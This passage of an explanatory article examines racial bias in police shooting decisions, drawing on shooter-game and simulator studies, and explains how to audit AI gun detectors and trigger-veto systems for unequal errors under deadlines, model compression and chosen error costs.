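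Pleskac and colleagues found that the starting point was no closer to "shoot" for Black men than for white men, and in Study 1 it was slightly closer to "don't shoot." This may be partly because of the game's design, in which a player learns a man's race only when the man appears, already holding the object. An officer may have heard a description from a dispatcher first, so the starting point could matter more on the street, or in a realistic simulator such as the one used in Milwaukee, than in the game.

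The data rule out a simple head start. The bias appeared in the drift rate instead, which the researchers note leaves two explanations that the data can't distinguish. Players may treat race itself as a sign of danger and add it to what they see in the man's hand. Or they may judge only the object, but apply a lower standard for Black men each time they turn a glimpse into evidence. An ambiguous glimpse would then count as neutral when the man is White and as evidence for shooting when he is Black.

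An experiment within Study 3 shows how easy it is to mistake the cause of a change in c. The researchers blurred the object on half of the trials. Misses rose from 9% to 13%, but false alarms fell from 12% to 10%, so blurring did more than make the task harder, which should have increased both. The signal detection analysis showed a stricter criterion and no credible change in d′. Pleskac and colleagues think blurring changed the evidence, because a sharp picture of a phone or wallet looks a little like a gun and blurring removes some of the resemblance. An auditor who finds a different c with a poor camera should likewise check whether the camera changed the scores before attributing the difference to the alert threshold.

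The right remedy depends on where the bias enters. Telling people to take more time would reduce their errors for both groups, but the evidence they gathered would still be unequal. In the pooled analysis, players already did something like this by setting slightly wider boundaries for Black men, perhaps to control their own prejudice. This caution would have protected some unarmed Black men, but it would also have made players even less likely to fail to shoot armed Black men than armed White ones. Pleskac and colleagues suggest training people to attend only to the object, but they want tests with police officers first.

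Researchers can also use brain imaging to test whether the evidence itself differs. Payne thought that people in his weapon identification task usually saw the tool correctly but then failed to control their answer. Columbia University's *Racial Stereotypes Can Make Us See Weapons Where They Don’t Exist* (2025) describes a study led by the psychologist Jon Freeman that challenges this. His team scanned the brains of 31 people while they looked at tools and weapons paired with faces of Black or White men. When a tool was paired with a Black face, activity in the brain regions that process objects shifted towards the pattern for weapons. People whose activity shifted more also took longer to correctly classify tools paired with Black faces. The team found the same behavioral bias in 422 people it tested online.

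This supports the idea that race changes what people see, at least briefly, but it is weaker evidence about whether that change comes before the brain's first guess at an answer. The scanner measures blood flow, which responds over several seconds, so the guess could have caused the change in the visual regions. Thirty-one people is also a small sample for a correlation between brain activity and delay, which can vary a good deal between samples of that size. Payne's explanation and Freeman's could both be right, since a person might see a tool slightly inaccurately and also lose control of the answer.

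### Answers that come too late

Players missed the deadline on 3% of trials in Study 1 and about 10% in Study 2, and the computer recorded neither their answer nor their time on those trials. Pleskac and colleagues filled in the missing answers by assuming that late answers would have been correct as often as those given in time. Henrich and Klauer (2026) reanalyzed both datasets in *Modeling truncated and censored data with the diffusion model in Stan* to see how much the treatment of these trials matters.

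The crudest method is to discard the late answers and analyze the rest as if there had been no deadline. Because the discarded trials are the slow ones, players then appear faster than they were. In Study 2, this made the estimated boundary separation too small and the drift rates somewhat too strong, so players looked less cautious and better at reading the object. The distortion was minor in Study 1, which had fewer late answers. Henrich and Klauer recommend using the model to calculate how likely each trial is to run past the deadline. This uses the number of late answers without guessing what they would have been, and it gave nearly the same estimates as the original analysis.

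They also tried a method that allowed for the deadline but ignored how many answers were late. If players had decided the way the diffusion model describes, this method should have given similar estimates with more uncertainty. Instead, the estimates were quite different, with wider boundaries and weaker drift rates. The model fit the data poorly. Even with the recommended method, it predicted about 500 late answers in Study 1, where there were 168. Players may have guessed or let their minds wander on some trials, or changed their approach after being told they were too slow. The intervals for the drift rates in the table above assume that the model is right, so the drift rates are less certain than those intervals suggest. The error rates in Study 4 do not depend on the model.

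The number of late answers can also differ between groups. In Study 1, players ran out of time on 72 trials with unarmed Black men and 52 with unarmed White men. The same players wrongly shot fewer unarmed Black men than unarmed White men, so an analyst who discarded late trials would conclude that unarmed Black men fared better. But a system that fired whenever time ran out would have shot 20 more unarmed Black men than unarmed White men on those late trials. For armed men the difference was reversed, with 15 late answers for Black men and 29 for White men. In Study 2 the numbers for unarmed men were almost equal, at 346 and 342, so an auditor would need to check whether late answers differ between groups in each case.

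### What a deadline does to a machine

Most detectors don't keep a running total like the one in the diffusion model, so their errors need not follow the human pattern. A deadline limits how much computing a program can do. To meet it, the developer may give the program fewer video frames, replace it with a smaller model, stop its calculations early or shorten its reasoning. If the program still hasn't finished by the deadline, a default takes effect.

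The number of frames a detector uses is the closest parallel to a person's deadline. Suppose a detector averages its scores over several frames and raises an alarm when the average exceeds 0.5. On average, guns score 1.0, and harmless objects score 0 when members of group A hold them and 0.1 when members of group B do. Each frame's score varies randomly around these averages, with a standard deviation of 1.

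| Frames | False alarm rate, group A | False alarm rate, group B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 34.5% | 3.6 points | 1.1 |
| 4 | 15.9% | 21.2% | 5.3 points | 1.3 |
| 9 | 6.7% | 11.5% | 4.8 points | 1.7 |
| 25 | 0.6% | 2.3% | 1.7 points | 3.7 |

More frames reduce false alarms in both groups, but the ratio between their false-alarm rates keeps growing, because averaging removes the random variation and leaves the constant difference of 0.1. Whether the short deadline makes the detector more or less unequal therefore depends on the measure used. Real frames share lighting and angle, so extra frames help less than in this example.

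Developers have three common ways to make a model smaller. Quantization stores its numbers less precisely, pruning removes some of its internal connections, and distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. Research on how these methods affect different groups of people is recent and covers few kinds of task. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) examined speech recognition, where users spend time correcting errors. It reports that pruning half of a large model's connections more than doubled the gap in correction time between Black and Asian speakers. Quantization had smaller effects on the same model. Distillation narrowed the gaps between accents, but for one pair of models it widened the gap between ethnic groups.

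A gap between groups can widen even when the smaller model correctly identifies more of the cases it is meant to detect. In *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026), a distilled model predicted people's income from census records. It correctly identified more high earners in every racial group than the large model had, but some groups improved more than others. The largest gap in error rates between racial groups grew from 43 to 49 percentage points, while the gap between men and women shrank from 9 to 8. Some of the racial groups were small, so the growth in the racial gap may be partly due to chance.

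Averages can conceal such changes. After quantization, one language model in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) gave stereotyped answers roughly 6 percentage points more often about men and 4 points less often about women, so its overall rate barely changed. Results also depend on what the tester measures. In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), quantization affected the probability of a "yes" similarly for every group but increased the disparities between groups in the answers that models wrote. An audit should therefore test the compressed version that will be used and measure the output that triggers the alarm.

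Stopping early does not always make judgments worse. Some image classifiers have several exits, so they can give an answer before the data has passed through every layer. *Towards Anytime Classification in Early-Exit Architectures by Enforcing Conditional Monotonicity* (Jazbec, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that longer computation does not guarantee a better prediction for each case. In *Fair Multi-Exit Framework for Facial Attribute Classification* (2023), a program that judged features of faces became less fair in its deeper layers. Letting it stop early when it was confident cut the gap in error rates between groups by about three quarters and lowered accuracy by less than two points on average.

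Results conflict for language models that reason in writing before they answer. Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, gave three such models descriptions of people and asked them to predict income, reoffending or credit default. Each description had a twin that differed only in the person's sex or race. Without reasoning, the models answered the twins differently in 1.7% of 41,404 pairs. Reasoning removed 620 of these disagreements but created 3,508 new ones, raising the rate to 8.6%. The researchers also interrupted the reasoning at ten points and found that the new disagreements grew as it went on.

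These disagreements did not consistently favor one group. The gap between groups in the share of "yes" answers widened in four of the nine combinations of model and task, narrowed in four and stayed about the same in one, never changing by more than 3.5 percentage points. An auditor who compared only group totals would miss most of the disagreements, but an auditor who only counted disagreements might mistake inconsistency for bias against one group. Long reasoning may also diverge after any small change in wording, so changing an irrelevant detail in some descriptions would show how much of the inconsistency has to do with race or sex.

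*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) found that reasoning reduced bias in some models on a different test, which asked them to match words with social groups. On a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means complete agreement with the stereotype, the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 0.59 to 0.18 when it reasoned first. An OpenAI model without built-in reasoning scored 0.41 and one with it scored 0.13, although other differences between the two models may have contributed. The scores of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 barely changed with reasoning. The length of the reasoning is also a poor guide to accuracy. In *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025), longer reasoning went with slightly less accurate answers in one small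 model (correlations of about −0.15 to −0.23), possibly because harder questions led to longer reasoning.

These studies are weak evidence of how a gun detector will behave. They cover speech, faces, census records and text, and several measure stereotyped or inconsistent answers rather than false alarms and misses. They are a good reason for an auditor to test each version of a system, but they don't justify assuming that the fastest version is the most biased.

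### Running the same cases at several time limits

The direct test is a time-limit sweep, in which the auditor runs the system on the same cases under different time limits. The sweep should include the limit planned for real use, shorter and longer limits, and a run with no limit. For a detector that must answer within 400 milliseconds, the limits might be 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 milliseconds. The clock should start when the object becomes visible to the camera and stop when the alarm or other action takes effect, because network delays also use up the available time.

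At each time limit, the auditor should run the system as it would run in practice. If the developer would meet a 200-millisecond limit by switching to a compressed model, the auditor should test that model rather than cut off the full one after 200 milliseconds. The hardware and the number of cameras should also match real conditions, since a computer that meets the limit with one camera in a laboratory may miss it with fifty. Delays vary from run to run, so the auditor should repeat each case.

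For every case, the log needs to record the score, the answer, the time taken, the version of the model, the number of frames it used, and whether the system timed out and what it did then. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of the harmless people it judges in time, in both groups. It times out for 2% of group A and 6% of group B, perhaps because group B more often appears in crowded scenes that take longer to process. If the auditor discards the timeouts, both groups have a false alarm rate of 5%. If the system raises an alarm whenever it times out, the true rates are 6.9% for group A and 10.7% for group B. If it raises no alarm when it times out, the rates are 4.9% and 4.7%, but it misses every real gun on which it times out.

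The auditor then plots the false alarm rate against time, with one line for each group, and does the same for misses. A separate plot of timeouts shows how much of each error rate comes from the default. The lines should show the rates themselves, because the ratio between groups' rates and the difference between them can give opposite impressions, as in the example with the frames.

If the lines move apart as the limit gets shorter, the deadline is adding to the inequality. The auditor can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time, first running the full model on fewer frames and then the compressed model on all of them. A sudden jump at one limit often means the system has switched to another model or started to time out.

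The auditor should also check the alert threshold. Compression can raise or lower all of a model's scores, so the same threshold may produce far more or far fewer alarms than before. The first sweep should keep the planned threshold, because that determines what people will experience. In a second sweep, the auditor can adjust the threshold at each time limit to keep the overall false alarm rate constant. If the gap between the groups then stops changing with the limit, resetting the threshold may be enough. If it keeps changing, speeding up the model is affecting the groups' scores differently, and the developer will have to change the model or allow it more time. A gap that remains with no time limit has some other cause, such as the training pictures, and faster hardware will not remove it.

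## What realistic police simulators found

In the shooter game, players must press a button every time a man appears, whether or not he is armed. On the street, an officer who decides not to fire does nothing, and has usually watched and talked to the person for a while first. Pleskac and colleagues listed such differences among the limits of their diffusion-model experiments. They added that officers must weigh other things besides a gun, which is all that matters in the game. Two research teams, one led by Pleskac, have studied the decision in the kind of simulator police departments use for training. In Spokane, Washington, a team from Washington State University found officers less likely to shoot unarmed Black men than unarmed White men. In Milwaukee, Pleskac's team found the opposite, but only when the man was not hostile.

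### A session in the simulator

*The Reverse Racism Effect* (James, James and Vila, 2016) describes a session at the researchers' Washington State University laboratory. An officer arrives in uniform, locks away all weapons and phones, and puts on a belt with a real Glock pistol. The researchers have replaced the pistol's barrel with an emitter that sends out an infrared pulse when the officer pulls the trigger. The officer stands in a soundproofed room and faces life-size people on a screen three meters away, the average distance of police shootings.

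A researcher gives the officer a short briefing, for example that someone has reported a violent spouse and there are weapons in the house. Then the film starts, and the officer talks to the people on screen and tries to take control of the situation. At the climax, the suspect either pulls out a handgun and starts firing or pulls out something harmless, such as a phone. The equipment records to the millisecond when the officer fires.

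The laboratory filmed 60 scenes with professional actors, based on 30 years of police shooting records. It matched the scenes with White suspects to equivalent scenes with Black suspects. In one pair, the officer has stopped a driver for running a red light. The driver, who is polite but nervous, reaches quickly into the glove compartment and thrusts a black wallet out of the window.

### Spokane officers and unarmed suspects

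The laboratory's first experiments, published in 2013, tested 36 police officers, 72 civilians and 6 members of the military. All three groups took longer to shoot Black suspects than White ones. When participants made mistakes, they were more likely to shoot unarmed White suspects than unarmed Black ones, and more likely to hold fire against armed Black suspects than armed White ones. In the shooter game, this pattern would mean a stricter criterion for shooting Black men, the reverse of what Correll and colleagues found.

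For the 2016 paper, James and colleagues tested 80 Spokane patrol officers between August 2012 and November 2013. The officers had an average of 14.5 years of experience, and 76 were White. Each responded to six scenes a day in the laboratory on up to four days, which produced 1,517 trials.

| | White suspects | Black suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to shoot an armed suspect | 1.09 s | 1.32 s |
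| Standard deviation of that time | 0.98 s | 1.66 s |
| Trials with an unarmed suspect | 387 | 274 |
| Unarmed suspects shot | 54 (14.0%) | 2 (0.7%) |

James and colleagues reported a little over a threefold difference in mistaken shootings, in favor of Black suspects. But in their counts, the odds of a mistaken shot were 54 to 333 for White suspects and 2 to 272 for Black suspects, which is about a 22-fold difference. The natural logarithm of 22 is 3.1, so they probably reported the logarithm, which is what this kind of analysis estimates, as if it were the ratio itself.

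Such a gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance if the trials were independent, but many of them showed the same films to different officers. No officer saw more than seven harmless scenes with White suspects. If everyone saw the same seven, each film was shown about 55 times, and one film that fooled nearly everybody could account for all 54 mistakes. In the original shooter game, six misleading pictures were enough to change a result. James and colleagues found little sign that the mistakes clustered around particular officers, but they don't report checking whether they clustered around particular films.

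The delay is also hard to interpret because a few very long pauses can shift an average by a quarter of a second, even if most officers reacted equally fast to Black and White suspects. The slowest shot at an armed Black suspect came after 9.44 seconds, compared with 5.43 seconds for a White suspect. Median times would have shown whether a typical officer hesitated.

The officers also took an Implicit Association Test, which measures whether people sort pictures faster when Black faces and weapons share a button. Nearly all (96%) associated Black faces with weapons to some degree, but their scores did not predict their decisions in the simulator. James and colleagues take this as evidence that unconscious associations do not drive shootings. This evidence is weak because the officers shot only two unarmed Black suspects, too few to test well whether the scores predict such errors.

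### Fear of consequences

Officers were more careful with Black suspects, but James and colleagues think it unlikely that this was because the films made those suspects look less threatening. They had matched the suspects' language, demeanor, distance and speed of movement. The match was not exact, however, because the film of the traffic stop lasts 31 seconds with the White driver and 42 with the Black driver, which gave officers about a third longer to assess the Black driver.

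They prefer the explanation that officers fear the legal and social consequences of shooting a member of a historically oppressed group, and that this fear is so ingrained that it affects them even in a simulator. They cite the criminologist David Klinger's interviews with more than 100 officers. One recalled being about to shoot an armed Black man in the back and thinking, "They'll crucify me on the news tomorrow."

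The experiment did not measure fear, so this explanation is a conjecture, and it fits the civilians less well than the officers. In a university press release, *WSU 'deadly force' lab finds racial disparities in shootings* (2014), Lois James said that members of the public had also responded more slowly to Black suspects and made fewer errors with them. Few civilians have had reason to worry about an inquiry into a shooting. They may share a wider unease about harming Black people, but both groups also watched films from the same collection, so a quirk in the films could have produced the pattern in both.

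The name James and colleagues gave their finding also caused a dispute. In *Impossibility of a "Reverse Racism" Effect*, Roussell, Henne and colleagues (2017) objected to the research on conceptual, theoretical and methodological grounds. They argued that its crucial flaw was that James and colleagues knew too little about race and racism, which led them to make an unsubstantiated claim. This objection does not change the counts of 54 and 2, but it does affect what we can conclude from them. Officers who hesitate to fire at Black suspects in a laboratory might still stop, search or threaten Black people more often on patrol, which the experiment did not test.

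In 2020 James and colleagues published a correction to the wording of *The reverse racism effect* (2016), leaving its results unchanged. They acknowledged that they had misused the term "reverse racism", which implies that the subordination of communities of color has ended or that White people are now subordinated, and said "The Counter Bias Effect" would have been a better title. James had already called the behavior "counter-bias" in the 2014 press release.

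### Milwaukee officers and suspects who were not hostile

*Modeling police officers' deadly force decisions in an immersive shooting simulator* (Pleskac, Cesario and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 659 Milwaukee police officers. With the department's help, the researchers wrote eight scenarios, including two traffic stops, a domestic dispute, a shoplifting and a break-in at a warehouse. Each had a compliant version and a noncompliant one, in which the suspect was agitated and usually cursed at the officer. Both versions ended with the suspect producing either a gun or a harmless object. Ten Black and ten White actors played the suspects. Each officer completed up to 32 trials, for a total of more than 19,000.

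The nighttime traffic stop shows how small the differences were. In the compliant version, the driver says he is going to get his registration and reaches into the glove box. In the noncompliant version, he curses the officer for making him late for work and then reaches into the glove box. In both, he takes out either the registration or a gun.

Officers mistakenly shot unarmed Black suspects more often than unarmed White suspects, but only when the suspects were not antagonistic. The corresponding three-way interaction, which measures how much the effect of race depends on both whether the suspect was armed and how the suspect behaved, was 2.21 in log-odds (95% credible interval 0.37 to 4.09). The interval excludes zero but is wide, so the dependence could be slight or very strong.

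The number of shots followed the same pattern. When officers fired at unarmed suspects who were not antagonistic, they fired an average of 2.38 shots at Black suspects and 1.62 at White ones. Across all conditions, however, race made no credible difference to the number of shots. It also did not affect how often or how soon officers gripped their pistols. They did so on about 73% of their first eight trials, typically about 14 seconds into the scene. The difference between Black and White suspects therefore seems to have arisen late. This is consistent with the diffusion model, in which race affected the evidence officers gathered once the object was visible.

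Pleskac and colleagues had not expected the three-way interaction, and unexpected results are more likely to be flukes. They therefore simulated the experiment 100 times using their own estimates, and found the interaction in 81 of the simulations. This shows that the study was large enough to detect an effect of the estimated size, but not that the estimate is right, because the simulated data were generated from it. Testing the estimate would require new officers, and preferably new films.

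Testing officers with new films matters because the decision to fire depended more on the scene than on the officer. About 19% of the variation in whether officers fired was associated with the scenario, 12% with the suspect, and 7% with the officer. Only one actor of each race played each version of a scenario. If the compliant Black man in the alley moved his hand a little faster than the compliant White man, the difference would look like an effect of race in that scene. Pleskac and colleagues allowed for differences between actors and scenarios in their analysis, but they acknowledge that suspects' behavior within particular scenarios may explain part of the effect.

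The compliant and noncompliant versions of a scenario could also differ in more than the suspect's politeness. In the warehouse scenario, the compliant man reaches for his waistband as he crouches and, if unarmed, then puts a hand in front of his face. The noncompliant man goes back to prying at the door and, if unarmed, eventually takes a wallet out of his jacket. Reaching for the waistband may well alarm an officer more than rudeness does.

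The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack reviewed the study, with help from ChatGPT, in *Pleskac, Cesario, Johnson, & Gagnon (2025) find Evidence of Racial Bias* on his blog, Replication Index. He writes that officers were about 1.5 times as likely to mistakenly shoot unarmed, non-threatening Black suspects as White ones (interval about 1.0 to 2.0). He may have confused this measure with the ratio between the average numbers of shots, which is nearly the same at 1.48 (interval 1.07 to 1.97). The direction of the difference in mistaken shootings is therefore better established than its size.

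Schimmack mainly objects to the timing. He says the researchers collected the data in 2017. Two of them then published papers in 2019, one since retracted, that played down racial disparities in police shootings without mentioning the experiment, and the 2025 article does not explain the omission. In the researchers' defense, the 2019 papers were about real shootings, not simulated ones, and the team may not have finished analyzing the simulator data. But for eight years, anyone summarizing the simulator research lacked its largest body of contrary evidence.

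### Where accurate officers look

Both laboratories recorded when officers fired, but firing times don't show whether an officer who shot by mistake failed to look at the object or fired before using what they saw. Tracking officers' eyes can help separate these causes. Li and Cui (2026), in *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, reviewed 15 eye-tracking studies and found that accurate officers look at the suspect's hands and the object in them.

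In a Canadian experiment, 11 elite officers and 13 novices faced a suspect who pulled out a gun or a phone. Over their last six glances before acting, the elite officers increasingly looked at the object, from 18% of glances at first to 71% at the end. Novices often looked down at their own weapon instead. When the object was a phone, novices fired on 61.5% of trials and elite officers on 18.2%. In a German comparison, members of a tactical unit spent 17.7 seconds looking at suspects' hands and hips and only 2.6 seconds looking at faces, while one group of patrol officers spent 12.5 seconds on hands and hips and 8.6 seconds on faces. These samples are small, and the elite officers were also older, so experience and selection, as well as training, may explain some of the difference.

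Officers can look at the right place and still shoot an unarmed person. In a Dutch experiment, 36 officers faced a cannon that could fire plastic pellets at their legs. This threat raised the share of unarmed suspects they shot from 11.8% to 18.3%, although it had no significant effect on where they looked. Mistaken shots came sooner than correct ones, after about 380 milliseconds instead of 461. The researchers concluded that anxious officers expect a threat and start to fire before they have checked the object. In a later study, three weeks of realistic practice did not fix this. In another experiment, 20 minutes of practice at telling guns from harmless objects reduced errors to an average of 0.48 per person, compared with 1.34 in a control group. However, the participants were trainees, and the researchers tested them without a threat like the cannon.

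An auditor can check whether a gun detector has a similar weakness by covering the object in each test picture and running the detector again. If it still raises many alarms, it is responding to something other than the object, possibly the person or the place.

### Why the results conflict

The Spokane and Milwaukee results most likely conflict because of the films. The laboratories wrote different scenes, each used a limited number of them, and the Milwaukee results depended heavily on the scene. James and colleagues matched demeanor between Black and White suspects but did not report results separately for hostile and calm suspects. If their harmless scenes contained few calm suspects, or if one or two White suspects moved in unusually alarming ways, the same officers could have produced the Milwaukee pattern with other films.

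Officers also know that researchers are watching. James and colleagues never mentioned race to the participants, and they argue that a delay of 200 milliseconds is too short for a deliberate attempt to look unbiased. But the suspect is on the screen for half a minute before the object appears, so an officer has time to decide to be careful. The officers also took a test that paired Black and White faces with weapons, although the researchers hid it among an hour of other tasks. Li and Cui describe an experiment in which 106 participants showed the usual bias against unarmed Black men during practice but shot more unarmed White men in the main trials. They suggest participants may have been overcorrecting. Awareness of being watched cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the Milwaukee officers were also in an experiment.

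The fear of consequences has a similar problem as an explanation. James and colleagues ran their experiment before the police killing of Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in August 2014, and predicted that this fear would have grown many times stronger afterward. If Schimmack's date is right, the Milwaukee officers took part three years after Ferguson, yet they shot more unarmed Black suspects than White ones in the calm encounters. Spokane and Milwaukee have different police departments, so this does not refute the explanation, but it is evidence against a general reluctance among American officers.

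Local training may also matter. Plant and Peruche (2005), in *The Consequences of Race for Police Officers' Responses to Criminal Suspects*, found that officers at first mistakenly shot more unarmed Black than unarmed White suspects in a computer simulation. The difference disappeared after extensive practice in which race was unrelated to weapons. Officers whose department trains them with exercises like this might therefore do better in an experiment, at least for a while. Neither simulator study compared officers with different training, so neither tested this possibility.

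Finally, the researchers did not all count the same errors. The 2016 Spokane paper gives the number of unarmed suspects shot but not the number of armed suspects whom officers failed to shoot, so nobody can calculate d′ or c from it. It also includes at least one officer who fired a hundredth of a second *before* an armed suspect drew his weapon. Such a shot looks like a very fast correct response, but it would have been an error if the suspect had drawn a phone. An auditor who has a detector's timestamps should check for alarms that precede the object's appearance and not count them as hits.

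### Separate results for ambiguous scenes

The Milwaukee experiment varied hostility rather than ambiguity itself. Plausibly, open hostility puts an officer on guard against anyone, whereas race has more room to influence the judgment when a calm man reaches for something. *The MMRMA Deadly Force Project* (Aveni, 2008) had earlier studied police decisions in deliberately ambiguous scenes. The suspect's age, ethnicity, gender and clothing were all associated with being shot, while the officer's age, experience and gender made little difference.

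A test of a machine can easily miss a gap of this kind, for example if an auditor shows a detector 1,000 harmless people from each of two groups, mostly in scenes where the object is plainly visible.

| Scenes | Harmless people per group | False alarms, group A | False alarms, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 900 | 9 (1%) | 9 (1%) |
| Ambiguous | 100 | 10 (10%) | 20 (20%) |
| All | 1,000 | 19 (1.9%) | 29 (2.9%) |

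In the ambiguous scenes, the detector is twice as likely to flag a harmless member of group B as a harmless member of group A. Over all scenes, the gap is only one percentage point, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven, so the auditor might well report no significant difference. With 1,000 ambiguous scenes for each group, the same detector would produce about 100 false alarms for group A and 200 for group B, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

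Two groups can even have the same overall flag rate when their rates differ in both calm and hostile scenes. If a detector flags 10% of group A and 15% of group B in calm scenes, but 20% of group A and 15% of group B in hostile scenes, and the test has equal numbers of calm and hostile scenes, the overall rate is 15% for both groups.

An auditor should therefore include many ambiguous scenes and report their error rates separately. A test of mostly hard cases exaggerates how often the detector will raise false alarms in use, so the overall rate has to weight each kind of scene by how common it is where the detector will operate. The auditor also needs to set the categories before seeing the results, because sorting the scenes in enough ways afterwards will turn up a gap somewhere. One way is to ask people who have not seen the detector's answers to judge each clip, and to classify a scene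 as ambiguous if they disagree about the object. Tone of voice and hand movements should vary independently. Otherwise, an apparent difference between calm and hostile scenes could be due to whether the hand was in a jacket or at a waistband.

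## Deciding which errors the audit must measure

The 2016 Spokane paper counted only one of the two kinds of error. An auditor can avoid such gaps by writing a short statement before running any test. The statement sets out what the machine judges, what happens as a result, who suffers from each kind of error, how long the machine has to answer, and what happens if it runs out of time. The table gives statements for two invented systems.

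| | School camera | Police pistol with a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment | Is this object a gun? | Is this object a weapon? |
| Action | Alert a guard | Unlock the trigger |
| Who bears a false alarm | The person the guard or police stop | The unarmed person whom the officer shoots |
| Who bears a miss | Everyone near the gunman | The officer and bystanders |
| Time allowed | 2 seconds | 300 milliseconds |
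| Default on timeout | No alert | Trigger stays locked |

The people harmed by a system's errors are rarely the people who bought it. When Omnilert's software failed to detect the gun at Antioch High School in Nashville, the company's chief executive blamed the shooter's position relative to the cameras, according to GZERO Media's *An AI weapon detection system failed in Nashville* (2025). Such a miss endangers people in the parts of the building that the cameras cover badly, so the statement should identify those parts. The statement also needs rewriting whenever the response to an alert changes. If the school later connects its alerts to automatic door locks, a false alarm does more harm, even though the detector is the same.

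A single accuracy figure doesn't show which kinds of errors a system makes or whom they affect. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025), a simulated autonomous weapon may operate only if its overall accuracy is at least 88%. Suppose such a weapon sees 100 lawful targets and 900 civilians. A program that never identifies anyone as a target is right 90% of the time and passes. A program that identifies all 100 targets but also mistakes 120 civilians for targets is right exactly 88% of the time, so it passes too, even if all 120 belong to one ethnic group.

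### How costs determine when to act

Once the statement names the errors, somebody has to decide how bad each one is. The shooter game does this with points: 10 for shooting an armed man, 5 for not shooting an unarmed one, −20 for a false alarm and −40 for a miss. If p is the chance that the man has a gun, then

average points for shooting = 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

average points for not shooting = −40p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 45p

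Shooting earns more when 30p − 20 is greater than 5 − 45p, which means when p is greater than one in three. The same answer comes from a general rule:

chance above which to act = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

A wrong answer scores 25 points less than the right one when the man is unarmed, and 50 points less when he is armed. Shooting therefore has the higher expected score when the probability that he is armed is above 25 ÷ (25 + 50), or one third.

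These costs also affect which of two unequal criteria looks mistaken. When half the men are armed, the criterion that earns the most points is −ln(50 ÷ 25) ÷ d′, or about −0.28 for a player with a d′ of 2.48. In Correll and colleagues' experiment with the 630-millisecond limit, players set c at −0.24 for Black men and 0.03 for White men. Judged by points alone, their criterion for Black men was almost ideal, and they were too reluctant to shoot White men. If the two costs were swapped, the best criterion would be +0.28, and players would have been too ready to shoot both, especially Black men. However, the points come from a game and don't show what police should do.

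The strength of evidence needed also depends on how common guns are. If one person in 1,000 is armed, rather than one in two, the evidence has to be about 1,000 times stronger to make the chance of a gun one in three.

One detector may also need several thresholds. Suppose a school considers missing a gun 1,000 times as bad as asking a guard to look at a picture, but only five times as bad as sending armed officers to a harmless student. The guard should then look whenever the chance of a gun exceeds about 0.1%, and the officers should come only when it exceeds about 17%. The auditor has to measure errors at both thresholds.

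### Who may set the costs

A vendor that ships a detector with a fixed alert threshold has already chosen how to weigh false alarms against misses, perhaps without noticing. If the scores are accurate probabilities, a threshold of 0.9 makes sense only if a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss. Few schools would agree with that if asked.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues that communities exposed to surveillance and military AI should hold binding power over its use. Civil rights advocates and representatives of those communities would sit on oversight bodies, have votes equal to those of technical experts, and be able to stop a project. The paper gives two reasons: these communities know which harms matter, and consultation leaves the decision with somebody else. It also presents a mathematical model of how such a veto would help, but the model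 assumes the veto is fully enforceable, so it can't show that real vetoes would work.

Their case is strongest for false alarms, which affect identifiable people who often had no say in buying the system. Misses are harder to judge, because a student who fears a wrongful search may also fear a school shooting, and people in the same community disagree. An elected body can weigh these interests in public, though it may neglect a minority. Either arrangement is better than simply accepting a default setting.

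The auditor shouldn't decide how much weight each error gets, but can record who did and repeat the analysis with other plausible weights. The auditor also shouldn't subtract a group's advantage on one error from its disadvantage on another. If a detector misses fewer armed members of group B, the people near them benefit, but a harmless member of group B whom the police stop by mistake does not.

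### The two errors of a veto

A veto can block a justified action (a wrongful block) or let an unjustified one through (a wrongful release). In a hypothetical example, officers meet 1,000 unarmed people from each of two groups and wrongly choose to shoot 10% of each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Officers wrongly choose to shoot | 100 | 100 |
| Veto stops the shot | 80 (80%) | 60 (60%) |
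| Unarmed people shot | 20 (2%) | 40 (4%) |

The officers treated the groups equally, and the machine created the inequality. But it also saved 60 members of group B, so removing it to restore equality would leave both groups worse off. The audit should report the reduction in each group and the remaining gap between them, so that whoever decides can see that repairing the veto is an option, along with keeping or scrapping it.

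The audit must count wrongful blocks separately, because a trigger that never unlocks would make no wrongful releases. Suppose the same officers rightly choose to shoot 100 armed people from each group, and the veto blocks 10 of those shots for group A and 4 for group B. An officer is then in more danger from an armed member of group A. A camera that too readily detects weapons in the hands of group B would cause both more wrongful releases and fewer wrongful blocks for that group.

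Testing the veto separately from the officers will usually make it look better than it is. Officers make most of their mistakes when the light is poor or the hand is half hidden, and a camera system is also more likely to err in those conditions. The veto is therefore more likely to fail in the cases where an officer has made a mistake.

| | Hard scenes | Easy scenes | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unarmed people | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
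| Camera correctly sees no weapon | 120 (60%) | 760 (95%) | 880 (88%) |
| Officers wrongly choose to shoot | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Veto stops the shot | 48 | 19 | 67 (67%) |

A laboratory test on all 1,000 people would find the camera right 88% of the time. At that rate, 12 people would be shot in the officers' 100 mistakes, but the actual number is 33. If group B appears more often in hard scenes, the veto will also protect that group less, even if the camera works equally well for both groups within each kind of scene. The auditor should therefore test the veto on the cases that officers got wrong, for instance by replaying simulator recordings of mistaken shots, and calculate the share it stops for each group.

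Officers may also become less careful once they trust the machine. Galliott and Scholz (2018) warn in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* that operators who rely on a system for hard decisions may lose some of their own moral judgment. In the first example, officers' mistakes would have to become five times as common to cancel the benefit for group A, but only two and a half times as common to cancel it for group B.

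### Proposals for weapons that refuse

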